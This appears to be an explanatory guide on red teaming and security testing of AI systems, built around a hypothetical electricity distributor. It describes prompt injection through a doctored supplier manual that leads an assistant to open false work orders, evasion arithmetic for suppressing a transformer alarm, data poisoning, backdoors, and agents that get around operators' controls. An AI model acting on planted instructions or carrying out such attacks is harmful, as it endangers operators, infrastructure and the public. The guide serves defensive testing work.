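# Security testing and red-teaming guidance for AI systems: what it should cover and who should use it

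## What security testing of AI systems is

Security testing of an AI system means attacking it, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. The testers can be employees, hired specialists or programs. They work within written limits, record what they try, and report the results to people who can fix the faults. Government agencies, standards bodies and companies publish guidance on which attacks to try, how to run a test without breaking anything, and how much confidence to place in a test that finds no weaknesses. Most of the terms come from computer security, where some of them were already loosely defined. Officials writing about AI have since used the same terms in incompatible ways, so they need to be defined first.

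### Models, systems and an invented electricity distributor

A model is a program that learned its behaviour from training data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A language model learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. An AI system is what people use: one or more models together with the software, data, tools and people around them. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, US federal law also defines artificial intelligence as a system, one that is machine-based and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. The distinction between model and system matters to testers because an attacker who cannot touch the model may still reach the database it draws on, or deceive the employee who approves its proposals.

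A hypothetical electricity distributor carries power from the high-voltage grid to 600,000 homes and businesses, and it runs two AI systems. The first looks for failing transformers, the oil-filled units that lower the voltage for customers. A model estimates each transformer's risk of failure from sensor readings of its temperature, its load and the gases dissolved in its oil, and engineers inspect the transformers it flags. The second system is an assistant built on a language model. It reads documents from suppliers (manuals, delivery notes, safety notices), answers engineers' questions about them, and can open work orders in the maintenance system. An engineer must approve any order that takes equipment out of service.

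The assistant is an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions with tools, because it opens work orders, which changes a record and can send a crew to a site. The transformer model only produces a score. A developer trained the assistant's language model, and a supplier packaged it as a maintenance assistant. A second supplier sold the distributor the transformer model. The distributor built neither product; it is the operator, the company that runs the product in an essential service.

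The transformer sensors are operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. Programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and open circuit breakers, are also OT. In April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Iranian-Linked Hackers Target US Water, Energy* (2026), the FBI and other US agencies warned that Iranian-linked hackers were tampering with such controllers that their owners had left reachable from the internet, and were altering what plant operators saw on their screens. The victims included water and energy organisations, which are part of critical infrastructure, the facilities and services (such as power, water, health care, finance and transport) whose failure would endanger lives or halt much of an economy.

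### Security and safety

The distributor's systems can do harm with or without an attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes security from safety, though people often use the words interchangeably. *AI Red Teaming*, a post Spring and Bawa wrote as officials of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), quotes NIST's glossary. Security is the ability to withstand deliberate, unauthorised acts meant "to cause harm or damage to a system". A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

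Suppose a sensor drifts, the model scores a failing transformer as healthy, and the transformer catches fire. That is a safety failure without an attack. If a saboteur had fed in the false readings, the same fire would also be a security failure. Other security failures endanger no one. For example, a rival who gets the assistant to reveal a supplier's confidential prices harms only that supplier's business. Few security engineers would hesitate to call this a breach, although NIST's wording is slightly awkward here because it refers to damage to a system and the system is unharmed.

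Safety tests are run "under defined conditions", and whoever defines those conditions for the transformer model will probably assume that nobody has tampered with the sensor readings. An attacker looks for conditions the engineers left out, so good safety test results are rather weak evidence of how the model will perform under attack.

### Red teaming and the checks that resemble it

Red teaming tests a system by having people or programs attack it as an adversary would, with permission and under agreed rules. Organisations also buy several other services under similar names, some much cheaper.

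In a vulnerability scan, a program checks machines against a catalogue of known weaknesses. The distributor's nightly scan might find that the server hosting the assistant has an old web library with a published flaw. The scan does not try to exploit the flaw, so it does not show what an intruder could do with it.

A penetration test goes further, but only within a named system. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) describes it as an authorised, simulated cyberattack on a network, computer system or application. The distributor might give two hired testers five days to get from the public internet into the work-order database. The staff would know about the test in advance. The testers might find two ways in, a leaked password and a badly configured interface, and write up both.

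A red team starts from an adversary's goal. In this example, it plays a dishonest supplier who wants a working electrical transformer out of service on the coldest night of the year. The team may alter a manual so that the assistant opens a false work order, call the maintenance desk with a plausible story, or do both. The staff on shift don't know about the exercise in advance. The team needs to find only one route that works, not list every weakness, and the exercise also shows whether anyone notices the attack.

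A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed way of scoring the outputs. The distributor runs its transformer model on 10,000 old readings, for which engineers already know which transformers later failed, and counts how many failures the model caught. It can repeat the test on next year's version and compare the results. But the inputs stay the same however the model responds, whereas an adversary changes tactics. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites a study of red teaming on 100 generative AI products, which concluded that red teaming and benchmarking differ fundamentally. In practice, people often use the term "red teaming" for sending a chatbot a stored list of known hostile prompts, but if nobody adapts the prompts to the replies, the test is closer to a benchmark.

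An audit compares records and practice with a stated requirement, without attacking the system. The distributor's auditor samples forty of the work orders that took equipment out of service and checks that each includes the name of the engineer who approved it. The distributor could pass this audit and still fail the red team's test if the engineer who signed had believed the doctored manual.

### From war games to chatbots

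The term "red team" dates from the early 1960s in the United States. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, ran simulations of the Cold War in which a red team stood for the Soviet Union and a blue team for the United States. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, used a red and a blue team to explore which contractor should build an experimental aircraft. These early red teams mostly argued from an opponent's point of view, to find the flaws in a plan before events exposed them. Computer security adopted the terms and narrowed the red team's job to breaking into an organisation at its request, often by deceiving staff or walking into buildings as well as through the network. The blue team defends the organisation without being told that the intruders are colleagues.

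When the practice reached AI, the target changed again. Someone testing a language model may never enter a network, and the finding can be something the model wrote. Srivastava and colleagues point out that testers now have images, audio and video to examine as well as text. They add that an organisation has to repeat the exercise, especially after a structural change to the application, because the same input can produce different outputs. Much AI red teaming also has no blue team and no element of surprise.

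### Two official definitions and two hard cases

The US government has defined AI red teaming at least twice. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. Dedicated teams using adversarial methods would do most of this work. The flaws to look for included harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the risks of misuse. CISA's definition, published in November 2024 in the post by Spring and Bawa, describes AI red teaming as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". The post argues more broadly that AI testing belongs inside ordinary software testing.

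A developer that attacks its own model before release fits the order's description of red teaming. The work is structured and adversarial, and the order required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. Read strictly, CISA's definition excludes this in-house work, which AI companies themselves call red teaming, because no third party takes part. "Third-party" could be stretched to cover an internal team that had no hand in building the model, but that is not its ordinary meaning. CISA's requirement has a decent reason behind it, since a company has some incentive not to look too hard at its own product. Still, it would be cleaner to treat a red team's independence as a matter of degree. When a supplier tells the distributor that its assistant "has been red-teamed", the distributor can usefully ask who did the testing.

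A stranger might discover, uninvited, that a certain phrase in a delivery note makes the assistant reveal other suppliers' prices. CISA's wording covers this case, because the stranger is a third party who has evaluated the security of an AI system. The order's wording does not cover an accidental discovery, which is not a "structured" effort. A methodical stranger is harder to exclude, because the order treats a controlled environment and collaboration with the developer as usual but not compulsory.

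Neither definition mentions permission. That seems to me the more serious omission of the two, and a program called ARTEX shows why.

 

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026 as open-source software for authorised penetration testing. It connects to outside language models and uses AI agents to carry out the steps of an intrusion. Phillips reports that by August at the latest, criminals were using it on organisations without their consent. The FBI calls ARTEX a penetration-testing tool, and *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts it among programs "originally designed for red teaming". The software takes the same steps in a test and in a crime, and the difference is whether the system's owner consented. A developer attacking its own model is therefore red teaming,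 but an outsider doing so uninvited is not, even if the company welcomes the findings, unless the outsider followed the rules of a standing invitation the company had published.

### Why US agencies now write "SI"

American readers may also see AI called "super intelligence" or "SI" in federal documents. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to use these terms instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order applies to websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, but agencies need not revise older regulations or contracts. The White House said the old name undersold what the technology can do.

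The new term refers to the same technology. Business Today quotes the order's definition, under which SI means whatever the existing statute covers as artificial intelligence. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. She also found some agencies still writing "AI" in December. A federal bulletin about "SI agents" therefore concerns ordinary AI agents, and anyone searching for US guidance needs both terms. Institutions have changed their names too. NIST's centre for AI testing and standards, once the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI, is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov reports that it recently wrote guidance on AI incidents with CISA and the National Security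 Agency's Super Intelligence Security Center.

### Why the matter is pressing

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers were using AI tools for several stages of an intrusion, with little human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that the campaigns had reached critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says the agency had already responded to many such incidents, some at critical infrastructure organisations. Martin reports that Britain's NCSC announced on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Much of the worry is about speed, since the FBI found that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

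These warnings are about attackers using AI, and do not by themselves show that anyone is attacking AI systems. The NCSC stressed that the weaknesses were not new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A sceptical manager at the distributor could fairly conclude that the company should spend money on passwords and software updates first.

But the distributor's AI systems depend on those same passwords and updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that ARTEX is particularly effective against systems that receive less attention than a company's main applications, such as supplier portals, employee tools and connections to third parties. In one case, attackers who compromised a cloud backup service gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts. The energy sector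 also has old equipment that nobody meant to connect to the internet, a weakness the NCSC raised in its annual report, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. An intruder who takes over a small supplier's account by familiar means can then send the distributor a manual, which the assistant will read. Password checks and software updates won't show whether that manual can lead the assistant to open a false work order, so someone has to test it.

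## Whether AI can be tested like other software

The distributor already has people who test software. Before a new billing program goes live, they compare it with its specification, try to break it, and watch clerks use it to see whether it suits the job. Engineers refer to this work as testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation that it suits its use. If AI can be tested like other software, the same people can test the maintenance assistant and the transformer model. Otherwise, the distributor needs a second process with its own staff and budget.

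Spring and Bawa, the CISA officials quoted earlier, argue that the existing software testing process, TEVV, is adequate for AI. They reason that AI systems are software, so AI testing has to be part of software testing, and AI red teaming is one part of AI testing. They add that engineers have used TEVV for more than four decades and that people who evaluate AI should avoid "reinventing the wheel". MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that advised the US government, had taken a different view, writing in a July 2024 memo on AI red teaming that AI systems are "uniquely vulnerable to novel threats".

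Spring and Bawa argue that ordinary software has always raised three worries that people often treat as peculiar to AI: that it can hurt someone, that it may fail in conditions nobody foresaw, and that its behaviour is hard to predict.

### A radiotherapy machine

Spring and Bawa's example of dangerous software comes from the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electron beams or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the United States and Canada. Tom's Hardware's *Notorious software bug was killing people 40 years ago* lists three deaths. Spring and Bawa blame a race condition, an error in which operations can run in the wrong order depending on timing.

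*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces the accidents that could be explained to two different faults. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the software could move on before it had acted on everything the operator had typed. At a clinic in Yakima, Washington, the program added one to a counter on each pass through its set-up routine and skipped a safety check whenever the counter read zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. An operator pressed "set" at that moment, and the machine fired at full power without the target that should have been in the beam's path.

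Software could kill people long before anyone connected a language model to other systems. It is less clear whether the testing methods of the time were good at preventing such deaths. The manufacturer, AECL, apparently left software errors out of its 1983 safety analysis. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure.

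The Tyler error also existed in an older machine, the Therac-20. It injured nobody there because the machine had hardware interlocks, which are physical devices that block the beam when something is out of place. Leveson and Turner concluded that safety is a quality of the system in which the software runs, not of the software itself. This is a problem for anyone who buys a tested model. If a supplier has tested a language model in a retailer's help desk, the distributor learns little from that test about what the same model can do with access to work orders.

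### Inputs that nobody can list

Spring and Bawa use automatic braking as their example for reliability. The software has to cope with slick roads, pedestrians who step out suddenly, and drivers who follow too closely. Designers model how the car moves, estimate how likely each hazard is, add a safety margin, and test whether the real car behaves as they assumed.

This method also works well for the transformer model. Engineers know which temperatures, loads and gas concentrations are physically plausible. They can't try every combination, but they can vary the readings across those ranges and state what they have covered.

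The assistant reads whatever a supplier sends, in any wording. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read. David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, advises in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against relying on filters for known bad phrases, because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack".

A defender of CISA could reply that nobody lists every input to an ordinary program either. NGINX, a widely used web server, has to handle almost any sequence of bytes that arrives from the network, but its testers have tools that help them recognise failures. In 2021 the security company X41 D-Sec found a flaw that made NGINX write outside the memory it had reserved. The company's *Advisory X41-2021-002* (2021) reports that two standard memory-checking tools always detect the error. A tester can send the server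 odd inputs overnight and leave such a tool to report any memory errors it detects.

Testers of the assistant can automate some of this. If they forge a safety notice, any work order that results from it is a failure, and a script can count those. But someone who knows transformers has to read the assistant's answers to catch subtly wrong advice about transformer oil. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that language models can judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. The unlimited supply of inputs is an old problem, but the shortage of automatic ways to tell a bad output from a good one is newer and takes experts' time.

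### Unpredictable in what sense?

Spring and Bawa's weakest claim is that software systems are "fundamentally probabilistic". They cite Rice's theorem, which holds that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem has nothing to do with chance, and it applies just as much to programs that give the same output every time. It also doesn't stop an engineer from proving something about a particular program.

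The NGINX flaw, which Spring and Bawa also cite, doesn't involve much chance either. When the server received a specially crafted reply to a request for an internet address, it wrote a single byte, a dot, just past the end of its reserved memory. They say that a change of a byte or so can give an attacker total control of a machine. The developers' own notice, *nginx security advisory (CVE-2021-23017)* (Dounin, 2021), describes a more limited risk, in which the attacker could crash a process or potentially run code, and only if the server's owner had switched on a certain feature and the attacker could forge the replies. The visible damage varied with the layout of memory, but the stray byte came from a fixed mistake in the code. The case shows that a tiny change in input can have a very large effect, as it can in AI models, but this sensitivity is not the same as randomness.

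Intermittent faults, such as race conditions, were already hard for testers to catch in conventional software forty years ago. One caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to overdose a patient at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The manufacturer, AECL, said an overdose was impossible and suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April, and a second overdose followed four days later. AECL's quality assurance manager told a users' meeting that the software had had 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

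A race condition is a defect that engineers try to remove, whereas developers make language models vary their answers on purpose, as Spring and Bawa acknowledge. A tester who tries an attack once and sees it fail has therefore learned little. Yet *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for evaluating the security of AI systems, cites a study that found most security testing tools for language models treat each run as an isolated event.

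### Faults without a line to fix

Some software flaws can be fixed by changing a few lines of code, but a flaw in a trained model may have no such lines to change. X41 D-Sec's suggested fix for a flaw in NGINX changed two lines. The company reported the flaw on 30 April 2021, and fixed versions were available by 25 May. The fix for the Yakima fault was even simpler. It set the variable to a fixed non-zero number instead of adding one to it. Spring and Bawa note that the lines to change can be hard to find when the flaw is a race condition.

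David C explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field such as the name box of a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never treats a name as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

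Conventional software also has security flaws that can't be fixed, though. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) mentions Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks and is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Defenders block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out, and put other protections around the weak part.

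Testing is therefore still useful when there is no patch, but the owner has to use the report differently. A finding from a penetration test normally closes when someone installs a fix and repeats the attack. The distributor may have to leave the finding "a doctored manual can produce a false work order" open for years and limit the damage from outside the model. For instance, the maintenance system could reject any order to disconnect a transformer unless an engineer has already filed an inspection record. David C recommends safeguards like this, which don't depend on a language model, and adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Similarly, correcting each software fault in the Therac-25 as it turned up did not make the machine safe, and the 1987 redesign added hardware safeguards.

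The effects of an update are also harder to predict in an AI system. When ordinary software changes, testers rerun old tests, which is called regression testing. If a programmer alters two lines of NGINX, colleagues can read them and work out which functions they might affect. Retraining a language model can change billions of numbers at once, and nobody can work out the effects by reading them. An attack that failed last month may now succeed. If the supplier hosts the assistant, this can happen without anyone at the distributor installing anything.

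Leaving a model unchanged isn't safe either. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes drift, the decline in a model's performance as the world moves away from the conditions in its training data. A few unusually hot summers could cause drift in the transformer model. Its owner must then choose between a model that is getting worse and a new one that may fail in unfamiliar ways.

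### How much "tactical" can cover

Spring and Bawa accept that testing AI needs different tools and technical details from testing other software. They call these differences tactical and say that none is large enough "to warrant a drastically different approach". They consider the two processes quite similar at the strategic and operational levels, and say that using one for both saves the time and money an organisation would spend on a parallel process.

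New software for generating hostile documents is clearly a tactical matter, but the decision to run a system with a known flaw that nobody can repair is not merely tactical, because it bears on whether to use the system at all. TEVV has a place for that decision, since validation can show that a product doesn't suit its purpose. So CISA is probably right about where AI testing belongs in an organisation. Its three comparisons don't establish this by themselves, because old methods may not be enough to deal with AI's problems even if old software shares them.

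A better argument for CISA's conclusion is that AI products also fail in the same ways as other software. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a test of an AI video-processing application that contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component. An attacker could upload a malicious file that made the service send requests to internal resources. The owners updated the component and isolated it from the network. A team that examined only the model would have missed the problem.

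### Mixed teams or a wider question

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, want AI red teaming to become a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming. They draw on an earlier review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning a system for weaknesses or exploiting a conventional flaw. An attacker takes whichever route is easiest, so each group left out part of what an attacker would try. They propose mixed teams, formed by adding AI specialists to cyber teams or security specialists to AI teams.

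The review covers published papers, and practice may be less divided. Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024 and looked for both kinds of weakness. But few operators have such a team, and a distributor that hires one firm to test its network and another to test its chatbot could easily leave the same gap.

Some researchers would rather keep the fields apart, with separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate rewards for finding them. They fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues respond that AI systems have the same kinds of vulnerabilities as other software, even if the systems themselves differ in kind. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of AI failures that people cannot predict, explain or patch. Their more persuasive argument is that components that are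 secure individually can be vulnerable in combination. The doctored manual is dangerous only because the assistant can open work orders and an engineer may trust it, so two teams working separately could each pass their half of the system and miss the danger.

Majumdar and colleagues think the problem is broader than who is on the team. They argue that red teaming in AI has narrowed from challenging plans to looking for flaws in finished models. They want it to cover seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Lawyers, managers and specialists in the system's field of use would take part alongside engineers.

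The Therac-25 case is good evidence for this wider view. In February 1986, AECL wrote to the Yakima clinic that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred, although it had known of an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, since the previous July. Testing the code would not have exposed this false assurance. But a red team that reviews everything from the first idea to the deletion of old data is hard to distinguish from good management, and the distributor could not easily write a contract for it. It makes more sense to reserve the term "red teaming" for attacks and to decide whether AI is needed during project approval, when someone has the authority to say no.

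Majumdar and colleagues agree with CISA that red teaming belongs within TEVV. They also acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not fully apply to AI systems, which behave probabilistically and depend heavily on the people around them.

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) gives a rough idea of how far an existing method can be applied to AI systems. It describes an experiment with a security version of a hazard analysis that Leveson developed after her work on the Therac-25. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, then the hazards that could cause them, then the commands that could create each hazard, and then the attacks that could trigger those commands. A blue team used the method to protect an imaginary swarm of AI-controlled surveillance drones, and a red team used it to plan attacks.

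The red team came up with 21 attacks. The blue team had failed to anticipate 11 of them, and 10 were scored as at least partly successful. In one successful attack, decoys drew a drone away from the real intruders even though its model worked as intended, because the drone was designed to investigate anything ambiguous. This was a planning exercise on one system and didn't compare the old analysis with another method. The organisers also judged that some attacks, such as printed patterns meant to hide people from the drone's camera, would need practical tests. Still, the exercise suggests that the old analysis finds weaknesses in the whole system that a model-only test would miss, and that defenders who rely on this analysis alone will overlook a lot.

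### What to reuse and what to add

US agencies have mostly followed the course that Spring and Bawa proposed. In May 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and their counterparts in four allied countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which urges organisations to align the risks of AI agents with their existing security arrangements. Edwards (2026) reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* that the guidance also advises organisations to introduce agents in stages and keep reassessing them as threats change.

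The federal guidance on AI incidents mentioned earlier also builds on existing practice, in this case NIST's established guide to handling cyber incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the guidance's ten voluntary practices for AI training and evaluation. The guidance adds measures for agents that act without instructions and get around their operators' controls, such as confirming that the agent is contained before letting it resume work.

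Guidance on testing can take the same form. The distributor would keep its present processes and extend them:

| Existing process | What carries over | What to add for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Project approval | Purpose, budget, a named owner | Ask whether the task needs AI, and list what the system must never do |
| Component scanning | Checks for outdated software, as in the FFmpeg case | Record the model's version, its settings and the tools it can use |
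| Acceptance testing | Tests against the specification | Repeat each attack, reword it, and have a specialist judge doubtful outputs |
| Penetration testing | Permission, written limits, attacks on the network and accounts | Put AI and security specialists on one team, and include documents and approvals as routes of attack |
| Regression testing | Old tests rerun after a change | Rerun them when a supplier changes the model, and on a fixed schedule to catch drift |
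| Tracking of flaws | An owner and a deadline for each finding | Keep unpatchable flaws open, and test the safeguards around the model |

Most of these additions take staff time. For regression testing, the distributor also needs to know when the model changes so that it can rerun its tests. Its contract with the assistant's supplier should therefore require notice before any change to the model.

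## Attacks on training data, predictions and confidential information

The distributor's testers need to know which attacks to try before they can extend their existing processes to AI. NIST publishes a catalogue of these attacks. It released a new draft, Special Publication 2400-102, on 9 November 2026 and invited comments until 18 December. The draft covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. NIST leaves other attacks, such as stealing the password to the model's server, to conventional cybersecurity catalogues.

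### How NIST sorts attacks

The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The previous edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts them the same way.

That edition separates predictive AI from generative AI. The distributor's transformer model is predictive because it turns readings into a score, and the distributor's assistant is generative because it produces text. The life cycle has two main stages, training and deployment. An attacker may want to make a system unusable, make its outputs wrong, or learn something confidential. NIST calls these violations of availability, integrity and privacy. Another goal, misuse, applies to generative models and means getting round the developer's restrictions.

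Capabilities are the parts of a system an attacker can access or alter, including the training data, its labels, the model, its source code and the inputs it receives in use. Many attackers have only query access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs like any other user. An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (everything about the model) to black-box (almost nothing). Few real attackers would have white-box knowledge, but Vassilev and colleagues recommend assuming it in some tests to see how well a system withstands the worst case.

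A tester can use these headings to write a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can access. A threat model for the transformer model might describe a contractor who services the sensors, wants a failing unit to go unnoticed, can alter readings and has never seen the model.

The main change in 2026 is the attention to agents. In its bulletin announcing the draft, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and points to a new index of such attacks. The 2025 edition had only a short, newly added section on agents, according to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* (2025). That edition also split supply-chain attacks into data poisoning and model poisoning, and renamed "abuse" as "misuse". The 2026 draft still lists the older attacks of evasion, data poisoning and privacy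 breaches among its keywords, but an operator whose main concern is a predictive model should keep the 2025 edition for reference.

The catalogue is not easy to use. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) complain that the 2025 edition describes some attacks several times under different goals. Model poisoning, for instance, has three identification numbers. They instead sort attacks by technique into eleven types. Their arrangement is simpler for planning tests, but NIST's numbers are useful in reports because testing firms may use different names for the same attack.

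### Evasion

In an evasion attack, an attacker changes a model's input at the time of use to make its output wrong. Many well-known examples involve images. Researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs to make a vision system misread them, and printed spectacle frames that make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else.

The standard formula describes the attack as a search for the worst case within a limit:

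**max L(f(x + δ), y), over every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε**

Here x is the true input, f is the model and y is the correct answer. The attacker adds a change, δ, which can move each reading by at most ε. The attacker looks for the permitted change that maximizes the loss, L, which measures how wrong the output is. Other versions limit the overall size of the change or the number of readings changed.

Suppose a simplified model scores an electrical transformer using its dissolved gas, load and temperature readings, converted to a common scale. The model multiplies these readings by 2, −1 and 0.5 respectively and adds the results. The weight on load is negative because engineers expect a heavily loaded transformer to run warm, so a high temperature is more worrying when the load is light. The system raises an alarm at a score of 1.0 or more. A failing transformer scores 1.2, and a saboteur can shift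 each reading by up to 0.1.

The correct answer is "failing", so the loss grows as the score falls. The saboteur lowers the gas reading by 0.1, which takes 0.2 off the score. Raising the load reading by 0.1 takes off another 0.1, and lowering the temperature reading by 0.1 takes off 0.05. The total is 0.35, or 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5), which is the limit multiplied by the sum of the weights with their signs ignored. The score falls to 0.85 and no alarm sounds.

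The same arithmetic shows which sensors the distributor most needs to protect:

| Readings the saboteur controls | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.15 | Alarm |
| Load | 1.10 | Alarm |
| Load and temperature | 1.05 | Alarm |
| Gas | 1.00 | Alarm, just |
| Gas and temperature | 0.95 | No alarm |
| Gas and load | 0.90 | No alarm |
| All three | 0.85 | No alarm |

If ordinary sensor error shifted each reading by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, with every value equally likely and the three errors independent, the system would miss this transformer about 7% of the time. The saboteur, who controls all three readings within the same limits, succeeds every time. A safety test that adds random noise could therefore make a model that is easy to deceive look safe.

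Real models are rarely this simple, so testers usually have to search for the worst change. With white-box access, they can calculate which small change to each reading would increase the loss fastest, make those changes, and repeat. With only query access, they can try inputs and learn from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Testers can also train a substitute model, attack it, and try the same inputs on the real model, since attacks often transfer between models.

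The limit matters as much as the search method. In image tests, it often represents what a person would fail to notice. For a power transformer, it should reflect what the attacker could physically do and what the distributor's other checks would let through. A dissolved gas reading that halves overnight may fool the model but alert an engineer. Researchers who tried to apply image methods to network traffic had a similar problem, because the methods produced traffic that could not exist.

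Testers should try crude methods too. A study cited by Vassilev and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found that attackers had disguised 100 of them. They used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. An equivalent attack on the distributor might make a sensor keep reporting last week's values.

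A useful finding states the attacker's access, the limit on changes to the inputs, and the result, for example, "A tester with full knowledge of the model and control of the gas and load readings shifted them by up to 0.1 and suppressed the alarm for 31 of 200 transformers that later failed." The supplier could respond with adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels, but this is expensive and usually makes the model less accurate on normal data. Mathematical verification can prove that no change within the limit will suppress the alarm, but it is hard to apply to large models. Many other defences have failed when researchers designed attacks specifically against them; one team got past 13. The distributor may do better to install a second gas sensor on a separate connection.

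### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning corrupts training data, or the model itself, so that the model later behaves wrongly. The attacker may want the model to be useless in general or to fail only on a few chosen cases, such as the transformers at one substation. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker must usually influence the model twice, first in training and then by presenting the trigger.

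The attacker needs a way to tamper with the training data but does not always need to control the labels. At the distributor, engineers label the sensor readings by recording which transformers failed. A contractor with access to the sensors could corrupt the readings, and the engineers would still label them honestly.

The distributor needs to retrain the transformer model as conditions drift, and attackers could exploit that retraining. Vassilev and colleagues describe this risk in industrial control, where plants use models to detect suspicious signals and often retrain them on recent operating data. An attacker who feeds in false sensor signals while that data is being collected can train the model to classify them as normal, so that it fails to detect the real attack.

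A few real cases have involved systems that were still learning from material supplied by outsiders. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after less than a day of learning from Twitter users. Attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted altered samples of ransomware to the VirusTotal service so that it would misclassify that family of malware.

A tester can start by listing everyone who can add or change training records. The tester can then insert harmless marked records into a copy of the data, see whether any check removes them, retrain a copy of the model and compare it with the original. Ordinary accuracy figures will show poisoning that damages the model overall but may not show poisoning aimed at a small group, so the tester should also break down the results by manufacturer, age and location.

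Backdoors are harder to find. Some tools try to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour, but they generally assume a fixed pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Another method trains a second model to recognise backdoored models, which can require building thousands of example models first. A tester with a week and a modest budget is more likely to report a weakness in access: "A contractor's account can add sensor records without review. After 60 altered records and one retraining, the test copy missed nine of ten failing units from one manufacturer."

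### How much poison a language model needs

The distributor can examine its own sensor records, but it cannot inspect the text a developer used to train the assistant's language model. Developers collect much of that text from the public web. Many researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training text, so attacks would become harder as training sets grew.

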